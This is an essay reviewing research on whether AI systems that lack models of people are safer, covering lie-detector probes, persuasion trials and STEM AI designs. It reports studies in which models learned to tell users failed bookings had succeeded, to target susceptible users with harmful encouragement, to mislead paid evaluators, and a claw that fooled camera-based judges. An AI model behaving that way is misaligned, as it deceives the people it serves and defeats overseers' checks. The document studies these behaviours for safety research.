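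They tested three lie detectors that use a model's internal activity or the probabilities of its answers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt told a model to lie, the detectors' median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85. On models trained to lie, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning did better, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the experimenters had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the model's belief.

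Detectors can also fail because they have learned to detect something other than lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on answers from models told to play characters such as a flat-earther. With Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes separated the characters' falsehoods from an ordinary assistant's true answers, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But only the false answers came with instructions to play a character, so the instructions alone were enough to distinguish them. When true and false answers followed the same flat-earther prompt, the AUROCs of two of those probes fell to 0.44 and 0.33, so they tended to rate the falsehoods as more truthful.

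In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the existing probes did worse than chance, which suggests that they had partly learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions. von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples where following the instructions meant giving a false answer. It scored 0.976 on the flat-earther type of test and perfectly on the formatting test. Better training data can therefore help a great deal, but the researchers chose this data to remove the misleading cues they had already found, and they expect that others remain.

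### How good oversight has to be

Shah agreed with Garrabrant that a system is harder to oversee when its permitted task is close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about oversight. He expected systems to learn some things about people, especially if developers give feedback on how a system reasons, but he also expected oversight to be good enough to stop them from manipulating anyone. He preferred making systems safer step by step to looking for a sharp dividing line. Besides reading a model's internal activity, his proposed methods included training on adversarial cases and checking what a system would have done in other circumstances.

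An imperfect detector can still be valuable. Cooney and colleagues rechecked an earlier probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. After they corrected an error in how its threshold was set, it caught 73.2%. Suppose a probe with those rates screened 3,000 transit designs, 30 of them deceptive. It would catch about 22 deceptive designs and wrongly flag about 30 honest ones. Twelve planners could examine those roughly 52 designs carefully, but about eight deceptive designs would go undetected.

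Whether eight is acceptable depends on what a deceptive design can do. It may be acceptable for a bus timetable that the city can change next month. Cooney and colleagues think it is plausible that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several. They consider a more ambitious hope, that lie detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, well out of reach. Garrabrant worries about very capable systems, where a single successful manipulation might be irreversible. Addressing that worry requires something closer to the ambitious hope.

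It is unclear whether detection will get easier as models improve. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it may widen. But Cooney and colleagues found that all four of their detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 models of very different sizes. That result covers only lies requested in a prompt. Nobody knows whether the trend holds for models trained to lie, because the ones tested were all versions of two similar models.

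The argument about independent audits also applies to lie detectors. If developers train a system until a detector no longer flags it, they may get an honest system or one whose lies the detector misses. Cooney and colleagues did not train any of their models to evade detection, so their reported error rates are for models that had not learned to fool the detectors.

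## Experiments on whether human models drive manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant expect a system that models people well to find it easier to manipulate them. But a system could also come to manipulate people by trial and error. Suppose a proposing system has no model of its readers, varies the layout of its reports at random, and receives a reward whenever the planning office approves a design. Reports with the tunnel's cost in the last appendix are approved more often because tired reviewers miss it, so training favours that layout. The system ends up exploiting the reviewers' fatigue without having a model of it.

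This system now contains a small human model, because it has learned which layouts people approve of. It learned this from the reviewers' verdicts, so removing psychology from its other training data would not have prevented it. To test Kumar and Garrabrant's premise, an experiment has to separate a system's prior knowledge of people from what it learns through their reactions, and few experiments do this cleanly.

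### Manipulation that nobody asked for

One case from 2017 comes close to pure trial and error. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot claw to grasp objects, using a reward inferred from people's judgements of its behaviour. The people watched through a single camera, and the claw learned to move between the camera and the object, which made it look as if the claw had grasped it.

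The program controlling the claw had not learned from human text, and it did not need information about what the evaluators could see. Training reinforced movements that looked right because they earned more reward. The inferred reward was in effect a simple approval predictor, so the whole set-up included a human model even though the controller started without one. A design that gives a human model to the approval screener but not to the proposing system has a similar split, so it might fail in the same way. However, blocking a camera is a much cruder trick than writing a misleading report, so the result may not carry over to written reports.

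Language models can learn subtler tricks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, to win good ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated sixteenth of its conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth.

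The researchers trained the model only to get good ratings from users. In one setting, the model tried to book flights or tickets with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the error. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In a second setting, modelled on therapy, users wanted encouragement to give in to habits such as gambling or drug use, and the model learned to give it.

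In the next experiment, only some of the therapy users were susceptible, meaning they rewarded harmful encouragement while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and to behave properly with everyone else.

The model saw a short profile of each user, and the profiles of susceptible users hinted that they were gullible, so it could have drawn on what it already knew about gullible people. A follow-up experiment removed that possibility by making the profiles differ only in favourite colour. The half of users who were susceptible liked red, and the rest liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target the gullible ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that calling a user gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful. If so, the model's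 earlier knowledge of people slowed the manipulation down.

In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, and the model could tell them apart only by how they replied. It gave harmful encouragement in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

The colour experiment is good evidence that a model can learn whom to manipulate by trial and error. It is weaker evidence that a model can learn how to manipulate them this way, because this one had already learned from human text how to reassure someone or make an excuse, and only had to learn when doing so would be rewarded. The users were also simulated, so their ratings reflect a language model's portrayal of a gullible person. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of real users who resemble the simulated ones would be enough to cause the problem.

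Filtering the training data helped only partly. In the booking setting, a second model removed conversations it classified as harmful. Its input showed when a booking had failed, and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. The trained model stopped telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, but it began talking them out of booking, which the filter often missed.

### Misleading paid evaluators

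In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model to score well with a reward model, on two tasks judged by real people. In the first, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

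Training the models raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed the share of correct outputs. On the story questions, evaluators accepted 41% to 47% of wrong answers before training and 65% to 70% afterwards, depending on the reward model. Their acceptance of wrong programs rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models learned to invent more convincing statistics and to keep their arguments consistent. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote.

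The programming result is especially relevant because that training used no human judgments. Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program. Training with this automatic rule, which checked programs about as lightly as people did, was enough to produce programs that exploited people's light testing.

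They also trained models that were rewarded for true correctness. These models had presumably learned just as much about people from text, but they misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. Changing the reward was enough to change how much the models misled evaluators.

The study has serious faults, however. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined its code and found that the reward models for the story questions never received the stories, so their scores could not reflect which answers were right. The code also cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. This left the model little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right.

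Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults in one of the two versions of the story task, switched to a newer model, and had it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they restored the cuts but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. They found that the code for the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and kept the programs short, which may have encouraged the cramped style that made them hard to check.

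The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training on evaluators' judgements has this effect, though these particular models did mislead real evaluators. The corrected experiment also fits Kumar and Garrabrant's view that systems fool reviewers when that is easier than doing good work. Once the model could read the whole story, correct answers became easier to produce and training favoured them.

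Chandna and colleagues accept that training for human approval rewards models for misleading people. They say this has already happened in commercial products trained on feedback from users instead of paid evaluators. (Carroll also worked on the study of simulated users.) Users may be easier to exploit because the model is talking to the person who will rate it. It usually has no information about a paid evaluator, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general.

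### Personal information and persuasion

If knowledge of psychology drives manipulation, a system that knows more about a person should be better at changing that person's mind. Many trials have tested this for persuasion, which includes honest argument as well as manipulation.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models, which in most cases tried to move them towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

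Some of the models had personal information about the participant. The simplest method put the participant's initial opinion, and their reasons for it, into the model's instructions. The other methods also used details such as age, gender and party to train either the model that talked to the participant or a reward model that picked its replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

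For comparison, models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Two techniques that draw more on psychology, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the simple instruction. Moral reframing recasts an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

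Other research reports a much larger benefit from personal information, but the figure may also include the benefit of replacing a human debater with GPT-4. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls personalisation decisive, citing a 2025 trial by Salvi and colleagues in which it raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%, which would turn an even chance into 64%. But *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes GPT-4's success with demographic information as a win over human debaters. If the 81.2% comes from that comparison, it cannot show how much the information alone added.

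Smaller studies have produced conflicting results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in the second of two studies but not in the first. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both, so a mistaken human model may be worse than none. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 performed about as well as professional political campaigners, but tailoring its messages to personas added little on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly personalised its messages, and notes that researchers rarely measure the psychological processes behind a change of mind.

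The trial by Hackenburg and colleagues is by far the strongest of these because it was large and compared the same kinds of conversation with and without personal information. But an average can hide effects on a few people. If personal information moved 2% of participants by an extra 20 points and did nothing for anyone else, the average would rise by 0.4 points, very close to what the researchers measured. Nothing in their results indicates such a pattern, but one would expect it from a system like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which gave harmful encouragement only to the few users who rewarded it.

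These trials also vary only what a model knows about one person. Every model already knew a great deal about people in general.

### Choosing the reply with the best predicted reaction

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a more general human model. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a participant's mind. A persuading model then wrote at least twelve candidate replies at each turn, and the predictor chose one. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about this small design change, using a predictor to choose replies.

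The predictor added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two openly available Llama models. The smaller one, which can run on a laptop, moved opinion by about 9 points with the predictor and 6 without it, matching a version of the much larger GPT-4o. For commercial models, which were already more persuasive, the average gain was only 0.6 points. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no clear gain. The predictor therefore helped more than imitation did, which is some evidence that an explicit model of people's reactions makes an AI system more persuasive.

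The predictor may not have learned anything very deep about people, though. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the predictor favoured replies with more claims. It also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had asked for falsehoods. The falsehoods were probably a by-product, since a model that the researchers told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A system that misinforms people in this way has learned to supply a lot of information without checking it. This is less sinister than deception but could do a city's planning office just as much harm.

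### Inferring what another person believes

Persuading someone does not necessarily require working out what they think. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game designed to separate the two skills. A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals, each with three effects. The persuader knows all nine effects and the target knows five. The persuader wins if the target picks the persuader's favourite proposal, which normally requires revealing two particular facts and holding others back. If the persuader reveals everything, a rational target picks a different proposal.

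In half the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, and in the rest it had to ask or infer. At first, the target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, gave no other information and changed its choice only when the facts justified it. Later, people replaced the program, first playing a role with assigned values and then choosing by their own values. The persuaders were people or o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

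| Target | Persuader | Success when the target's mind was hidden | Success when it was revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational program | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

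When o3 had to find out what the target knew, it did no better than chance against the program. It succeeded about half the time against people, though it made little attempt to find out what they knew. With people who held their own values, it asked an average of 0.6 questions per game about what they knew or wanted and disclosed about five facts. Moore and colleagues also calculated how the rational program would have responded to the facts disclosed in the role-playing games. In the hidden condition, o3 would have won only 2% of those games against the program.

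Some of this success was harmless. Human targets in the role-playing games almost never chose worse than the program would have with the same information, and in 19% of games they chose better. They sometimes accepted a proposal that suited both sides when the program would have kept to its first choice. The table's figures for people therefore overstate how often anyone was worse off because they listened.

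This study separates reasoning about a particular mind from other routes to persuasion more clearly than the others do. It shows that an AI model can persuade without such reasoning, but not that it can persuade without a human model. o3 learned from human text which arguments tend to work on people, and it may have relied on this general knowledge. Newer models may also be much better at working out what a target knows.

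The results in the revealed condition differ from those of the political trials. Against the program, information about the target's mind raised o3's success from 6% to 65% over about 200 games. The rise from 43% to 94% against people with their own values is much less reliable, since it rests on 41 games and is no longer significant under looser rules about which games to count. In the political trials a model could keep adding arguments, but success in this game depends on choosing the right few facts, which is much easier when the model knows what the target already believes. A proposing system with a file on what each council member knows and wants would be in the same position as o3 in the revealed condition. Even if the system were poor at inferring people's beliefs, it could use the file to decide what to leave out.

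### Measuring manipulation in the laboratory

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* directly studied manipulative tactics. In nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, Gemini 3 Pro was given a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering an investor towards a risky fund. Its instructions either told it to use manipulative tactics or gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

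The researchers counted eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the conversations about public policy. These appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when the researchers told it to use them and in 8.8% when they did not. The second figure is further evidence of unrequested manipulation, though the researchers had told the model to win people over.

More manipulation usually did not bring more success. On most measures, the two versions of the model changed beliefs and behaviour about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, and disparaging other groups with more. These are only correlations, because the model chose its tactics during each conversation. The model had its largest effects on financial decisions and its smallest on health, so results from a test on bus fares might apply poorly to a vote on a tunnel.

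Both versions of the evaluation used the same model, with the same knowledge of people, so the evaluation does not test what human models contribute. It does show that knowing the standard manipulative tactics and being told to use them may add little to ordinary one-sided argument. Its measure of success also counts people whom the model persuaded honestly.

### What earlier knowledge of people adds

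Withholding knowledge of psychology from a system would not remove the danger if the system could still learn from people's reactions. But prior knowledge may determine how quickly it finds a trick, because training can reward only behaviour that the system tries. Williams and colleagues sampled 160 conversations per environment in each round. A trick that a model tries once in a hundred conversations has an 80% chance of appearing at least once in 160. If the model tries it once in a million, the chance is about 0.016%, and reaching 80% would take 10,000 rounds.

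A model trained on human text readily produces excuses and flattery. A system trained on street plans and vehicle specifications would have to discover them by chance, and might never do so in an ordinary training run. Withholding human text could therefore make manipulation slower to appear and limit it to simpler forms. It would offer little protection against tricks that are easy to find by accident, such as moving a cost to an appendix or placing a claw in front of a camera.

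Knowledge of people's errors can also give a system a reason to withhold information. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) mathematically analyse an AI assistant that fully shares a person's goals. If the person makes more mistakes with full information than with partial information, the assistant's best policy may be to hide some of it to make the decision easier. For example, an assistant that knew the planning office handled long cost tables badly might leave them out. Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. The planning office might still object, and an assistant with no model of the office's mistakes would not have this reason to leave anything out.

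All the language models in these experiments had already learned from human text, so none of the experiments shows what a language model would do without a human model. The robot claw is the only case of a system that began without one, and it is a single anecdote. A direct test would take one system that had learned from human text and another that had seen only technical data, train both on the same human verdicts, and count how many verdicts each needed before its reports began to mislead reviewers. If the second system needed a million verdicts and the planning office issued a few thousand a year, withholding human models would give real protection. The system could lose that protection if an automated approval predictor supplied the verdicts, because it could issue a million in a day.

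## Building capable systems without human models

A system that had never learned from human text would probably be slow to find ways to fool its reviewers. But developers would still have to build one that could do difficult work. AI safety researchers sketched several designs for such a system before large language models became the usual starting point.

### Designs that leave people out

The oldest is the behaviorist genie. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, described it in *Behaviorist genie*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment. In Arbital's vocabulary, a genie is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. A behaviorist genie is one that cannot model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The name alludes to the psychologist B. F. Skinner and a period when, according to Arbital, scientists lost prestige by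 talking about people's inner mental lives. Such a system could learn everything about concrete and groundwater, but might have to treat a passenger as an object that walks at 1.4 metres per second and needs a seat.

Yudkowsky wanted the restriction to stop the system from modelling its users, its programmers, distant alien superintelligences and, to some extent, itself, which would make self-improvement harder. He called the restriction very severe, because it rules out many obvious ways of teaching a system what people value, and he expected the system to need most of the other safety work anyway. But he counted it among the few restrictions that might make an advanced AI system safer to build and still leave it able to do something important.

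There are two broad ways to build such a system. In the first, the system detects when a problem starts to involve minds and switches to a simple, approved model. This requires a reliable test for whether the system is modelling a person, even indirectly through something people have affected. In a city, that includes nearly everything, such as traffic counts and worn stairs. In the second, developers use only algorithms they understand, prevent the system from modifying itself, and approve each new subject it takes up. Yudkowsky worried about the workload if the system tried to open a new area of human modelling every second. If each check took a minute, sixty people would have to be checking at all times.

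Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, wrote in a comment on the article that it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also found it hard to imagine a system that its developers could control until it began to think about people. He would take that as a sign of a deeper fault, which would cause trouble some other way. This is a good reason not to rely on ignorance of people alone, but a weaker reason to reject it as an extra precaution, since a faulty system that cannot predict its overseers can probably do less damage than one that can.

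Kumar and Garrabrant suggest the less demanding approach of training on material with few people in it. They expect that an AI system is much less likely to develop human models if it is trained in a procedurally generated virtual environment, where a program creates new worlds by rule, than if it is trained on text and video that people made.

For some tasks, though, a generated world needs simulated people. A program can produce thousands of artificial cities for a transit designer to practise on, but this practice is of little use unless simulated passengers board the trams, and someone has to decide how they behave. Other tasks need no simulated people, but Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. For example, if every puzzle in a training set has exactly one solution, that is probably because people like puzzles that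 way.

A generated world may also contain nonhuman minds. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, simulated players learn to hide from and find one another, so they have to anticipate what opponents will do. Garrabrant considered reasoning about agents in general less frightening than reasoning about people, but still frightening. A system might attack its operators knowing only that they were agents of some kind. He did not know whether a very capable system could avoid reasoning about agents.

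### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, worked out a more concrete version in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). In the proposal he calls STEM AI, developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They also inspect its internal workings with transparency tools to make sure it is not reasoning about anything outside its sandbox.

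Hubinger judges each proposal partly by its outer alignment, meaning whether people would like a system that really pursued its training objective. STEM AI probably fails this test. In his view, the best possible solver of science problems would acquire intermediate goals that put it at odds with people, such as getting more computing power, which helps with almost any problem.

Hubinger hopes that training never produces such a system in practice, which is a matter of inner alignment, or what the trained model tries to do. A model that considers only its sandbox has no plans for the world outside. Hubinger shares Kumar and Garrabrant's worry that human models make a system more agent-like, so leaving them out may help here too. But a model that thinks only about science problems could solve one of them by building a second model, which might think about the outside world. Hubinger suggests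 either preventing the model from running any internal search for ways to achieve a goal or keeping any such search short-sighted, but he was unsure which would be right.

He also asks whether a proposal could compete with less cautious ways of building AI. In 2020 he could not tell how well machine learning would handle hard science compared with language. A model confined to science also has fewer uses. But he thought the economic gains from solving problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could easily exceed those from any other kind of advanced AI.

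His most serious objection is that STEM AI cannot help to align other AI systems, which every other proposal on his list could do. Its safety comes from not modeling people, and working out how to align AI with people requires modeling them. STEM AI could therefore produce technology that makes advanced AI much easier to build without making it any more likely to be aligned. One possible remedy is to use it to develop whole-brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer, so that emulated researchers could do the alignment work. Garrabrant mentioned a similar idea, in which the system invents the scanning technology, but he called it a silly plan and used it only to show that a system without human models might still matter a great deal.

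Hubinger's objection seems slightly too strong. Once people have stated the problem, some safety research is ordinary mathematics, such as proving that a control program never exceeds a certain speed. A STEM AI could find that proof without any information about why people wanted it. But its developers would still have to decide which theorems were worth proving, and that may be the harder part.

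### How much a useful system has to be told

Shah had objected to Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal on other grounds when it appeared, and he stood by the objection in his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant. He argued that people want very few of the things an AI system could do, and that picking those out takes a great deal of information about what people want. Withholding that information therefore limits how useful the system can be.

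Suppose there are 2^20 (1,048,576) possible transit networks. A well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the number that remain, so each answer provides one bit of information and twenty answers identify a single network. Suppose fourteen of the questions are about engineering, such as whether a tunnel floods or a tram can climb the hill. Answering them leaves 2^6 = 64 networks. The other six questions are about what residents care about, such as noise beside the hospital and the time of the last bus. A system with no information about residents has to choose among the 64 at random. If residents would accept only one of them, the system has less than a 2% chance of choosing it.

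The same count also weakens the objection, because most of the bits need not be about people. The rules of the board game go fit on a page. Picking out a strong player from all possible programs takes an enormous amount of information, but a computer can get it by playing games. The proposing system doesn't have to hold the bits that are about people either. It could hand over all 64 networks and let the planning office answer the last six questions itself.

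That works when few questions remain. Twelve planners can answer a hundred questions, but a real network involves many thousands of small decisions, too many for them to answer, and a system with no knowledge of people cannot identify the hundred that matter. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge much of this difficulty, writing that their approach requires someone to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that make no reference to people, without help from any system that models people. They also ask how a system such as a perfect theorem prover would lead to a better future if it encoded nobody's values.

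So the limit depends on the task. Shah agreed that some tasks give a system much more reason to model people than others, and favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing.

### Feedback on results and on reasoning

Shah began the 2021 conversation with the stronger claim that a system's task largely determines how much it models people, and that the source of its training feedback matters much less. If he was right, people could closely supervise the training of a physics system without teaching it much about themselves.

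The two men tested this on iterated amplification, a training method Christiano proposed. As Hubinger describes one version, a person answers questions with the help of an AI model, and developers train the model to imitate these joint answers. The person then works with the improved model, and the cycle repeats. The hope is that the system's ability comes from steps a person has taken and understood.

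Garrabrant replied that the person in this loop oversees the work as well as answering questions. Even if the question concerns a differential equation, the oversight draws on everything involved in being human. Shah then restated the point in a way they both accepted, at least provisionally. Results can be largely independent of people, since a predicted orbit either matches the observed one or does not. *Process-level feedback* is training feedback on how a system reached its result as well as on the result itself. It would be independent of people only if there were a correct standard of good reasoning that did not depend on who applied it. If there is none, the feedback contains a lot of information about the overseer, and the system will learn it.

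Suppose a system calculates the load on a tunnel roof in two ways and gets the same correct figure. If it is trained on readings from a pressure gauge, both calculations score the same, and the system learns about tunnels. An engineer grading the work might prefer the calculation that follows the order of her textbook and mark down the one with an odd shortcut. Training on her marks therefore also teaches the system what careful work looks like to her, and that knowledge makes her approval weaker evidence later.

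Shah guessed that process-level feedback might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold, though he said he had made the number up. In marketing it might add 1%, because the task already contains a lot of information about people. He said he had not appreciated this point before the conversation. It made him slightly more interested in systems without human models, but he still would not have put resources into them.

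Developers can avoid the problem by judging only results, or by replacing the human judge with an automatic score. Both men thought this would defeat the purpose of amplification and similar methods, which is to ensure that a system reasons in an acceptable way. Shah said that what remained would be something like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Correcting how a system thinks teaches it something about the developers, so those who want to avoid this have to let the system find its own way of thinking.

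Garrabrant saw one possible way around this problem. If the overseers followed a strict enough procedure, well-intentioned aliens could follow it almost as well, and the feedback would contain little that was specific to people. Another participant objected that information about the overseers would still leak through side channels. Garrabrant accepted this in principle but thought developers might get something very valuable out of the system before the leak mattered. Nobody has shown that such a procedure exists for reasoning that is at all difficult, and the engineer marking tunnel calculations doesn't have one.

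### Safer at first, then perhaps more dangerous

Without feedback on its reasoning, a system has to search a vast space of possible ways of thinking, in a process something like evolution. Garrabrant expected the result to be alien and hard to understand. With feedback, the system contains human models, and overseers can no longer enforce a simple ban on them. He did not claim to know which risk was greater. Because the risks are so different, he wanted researchers to work on reducing both, and he thought they were neglecting systems without human models. He was also dissatisfied with every existing plan, so he was drawn to an approach whose risks were poorly understood, since it might turn out better than it looked.

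His case combined three claims: that developers could build a general STEM system without human models, that it would be safer, and that it could do enough to save the world. He wasn't confident in any of them, but thought the chance that all three were true was high enough to deserve a lot of attention.

Shah was only a little more pessimistic than Garrabrant about each claim, but they disagreed more about the alternative. Shah thought that closely overseen systems would probably turn out well, and that a plan built on them was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant doubted that oversight could distinguish honest modelling of people from manipulation, so he had much less to lose by trying something else.

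Shah also thought STEM AI would be the safer design if a system is only somewhat smarter than people, because a system needs to understand people to turn on them successfully. He found STEM AI much more frightening at far higher capability. A system with its own goals would want resources, so it would have a reason to study the outside world, including people, and it could learn about them very quickly. A closely overseen system, by contrast, might at least have acquired the aim of helping.

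Garrabrant did not dispute this. He wanted to use such systems for a limited period, and said that human values have to be brought in at some point. Shah was content to postpone the problem this way. But neither had a good idea of how capable a system would have to be for the danger to return, and a developer relying on the safer period would need to know when it was ending.

### The scientific record to late 2026

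Shah's example of good scientific work without human models was AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned from protein sequences and from shapes measured in laboratories. DeepMind's weather forecasting system GraphCast (2023) is another example. It learned from about four decades of reconstructed weather records and outperformed the leading conventional system on most measures. The data for both contain faint traces of people. Biologists have measured more of the proteins that interest them, for instance, but nothing in a protein database would help a system mislead a planning office.

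These systems support Garrabrant's first claim only for narrow problems with plentiful data and a clear measure of success. GraphCast cannot predict how proteins fold or answer questions that nobody has posed yet. Shah expected general reasoning to be so much easier to learn with human examples that developers would nearly always use them.

The mathematical results of 2026 fit his expectation. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, a general-purpose model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge describes steering the work towards a promising analogy, after which Claude outpaced him. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites reporting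 that this took months of repeated, expert-guided work, and that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years.

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem needed less conversation. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an internal system proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The company's agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, according to its account quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

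Claude learned from a vast amount of human text, most of it not about mathematics, and from feedback on how it should behave towards people. Much less is publicly known about how OpenAI trained its internal model. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who was working on related problems with Alpöge, had been putting his drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In an account quoted by Willison, Buckmaster says he asked whether the model had trained on those sessions. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, and when he asked again about training, he got no answer. OpenAI has since denied that his recent prompts could have influenced the model. If a mathematician cannot find out whether a model trained on his own drafts, an outside inspector is unlikely to be able to establish from a company's public statements that a model learned nothing about people.

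These proofs do not show that mathematics needs human models. Fifty years of number theory was written by humans but contains very little psychology, and a model might have learned it without also reading novels and advice columns. The leading companies have put most of their effort into general models, so those models would hold the records whether or not knowledge of people helped. To find out whether it helped, someone would have to train a model of similar size on technical material alone and give it the same problems.

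During months of joint work, Claude had to understand what Alpöge meant by unfinished suggestions, and knowledge of people may have helped in this one respect. A system that could not understand them would have needed every problem stated formally. Kumar and Garrabrant foresaw this difficulty in turning vague requests into correct specifications.

The proofs also weaken one reason for avoiding human models in mathematics. A formal proof has to satisfy a checking program, but no such checker exists for a transit network, so a planning office relies on people's judgement, which a system can learn to exploit. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes running all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof through Lean and then putting everything the theorems depend on through a second checker that other people had written. Neither found an error. Knowledge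 of human psychology doesn't help a model pass such a check, which comes close to a fully independent audit. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but for that they only need to read a few lines instead of 17 million.

Hubinger's worry about lopsided progress now looks more pressing, and it applies whether or not a system models people. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including building better AI. There is no such test for whether people would approve of a system's conduct.

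### Strong systems trained on little human data

The best evidence that a system can become very strong without human examples still comes from games. The version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that beat the go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules alone, played millions of games against itself, and beat that version 100 games to 0.

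Something similar has worked in a small part of mathematics. For AlphaGeometry (2024), DeepMind researchers had a computer draw random geometric figures, deduce facts about them, and turn the results into about 100 million practice problems with proofs. They trained a language model from scratch on these problems and paired it with a program that applies fixed rules of deduction. Together they solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. This is close to STEM AI as Hubinger described it. But both go and school geometry have exact rules, so a computer can generate unlimited practice and check the results without human help. Garrabrant thought similar methods might extend to physics in a simulator, though he admitted this looked hard.

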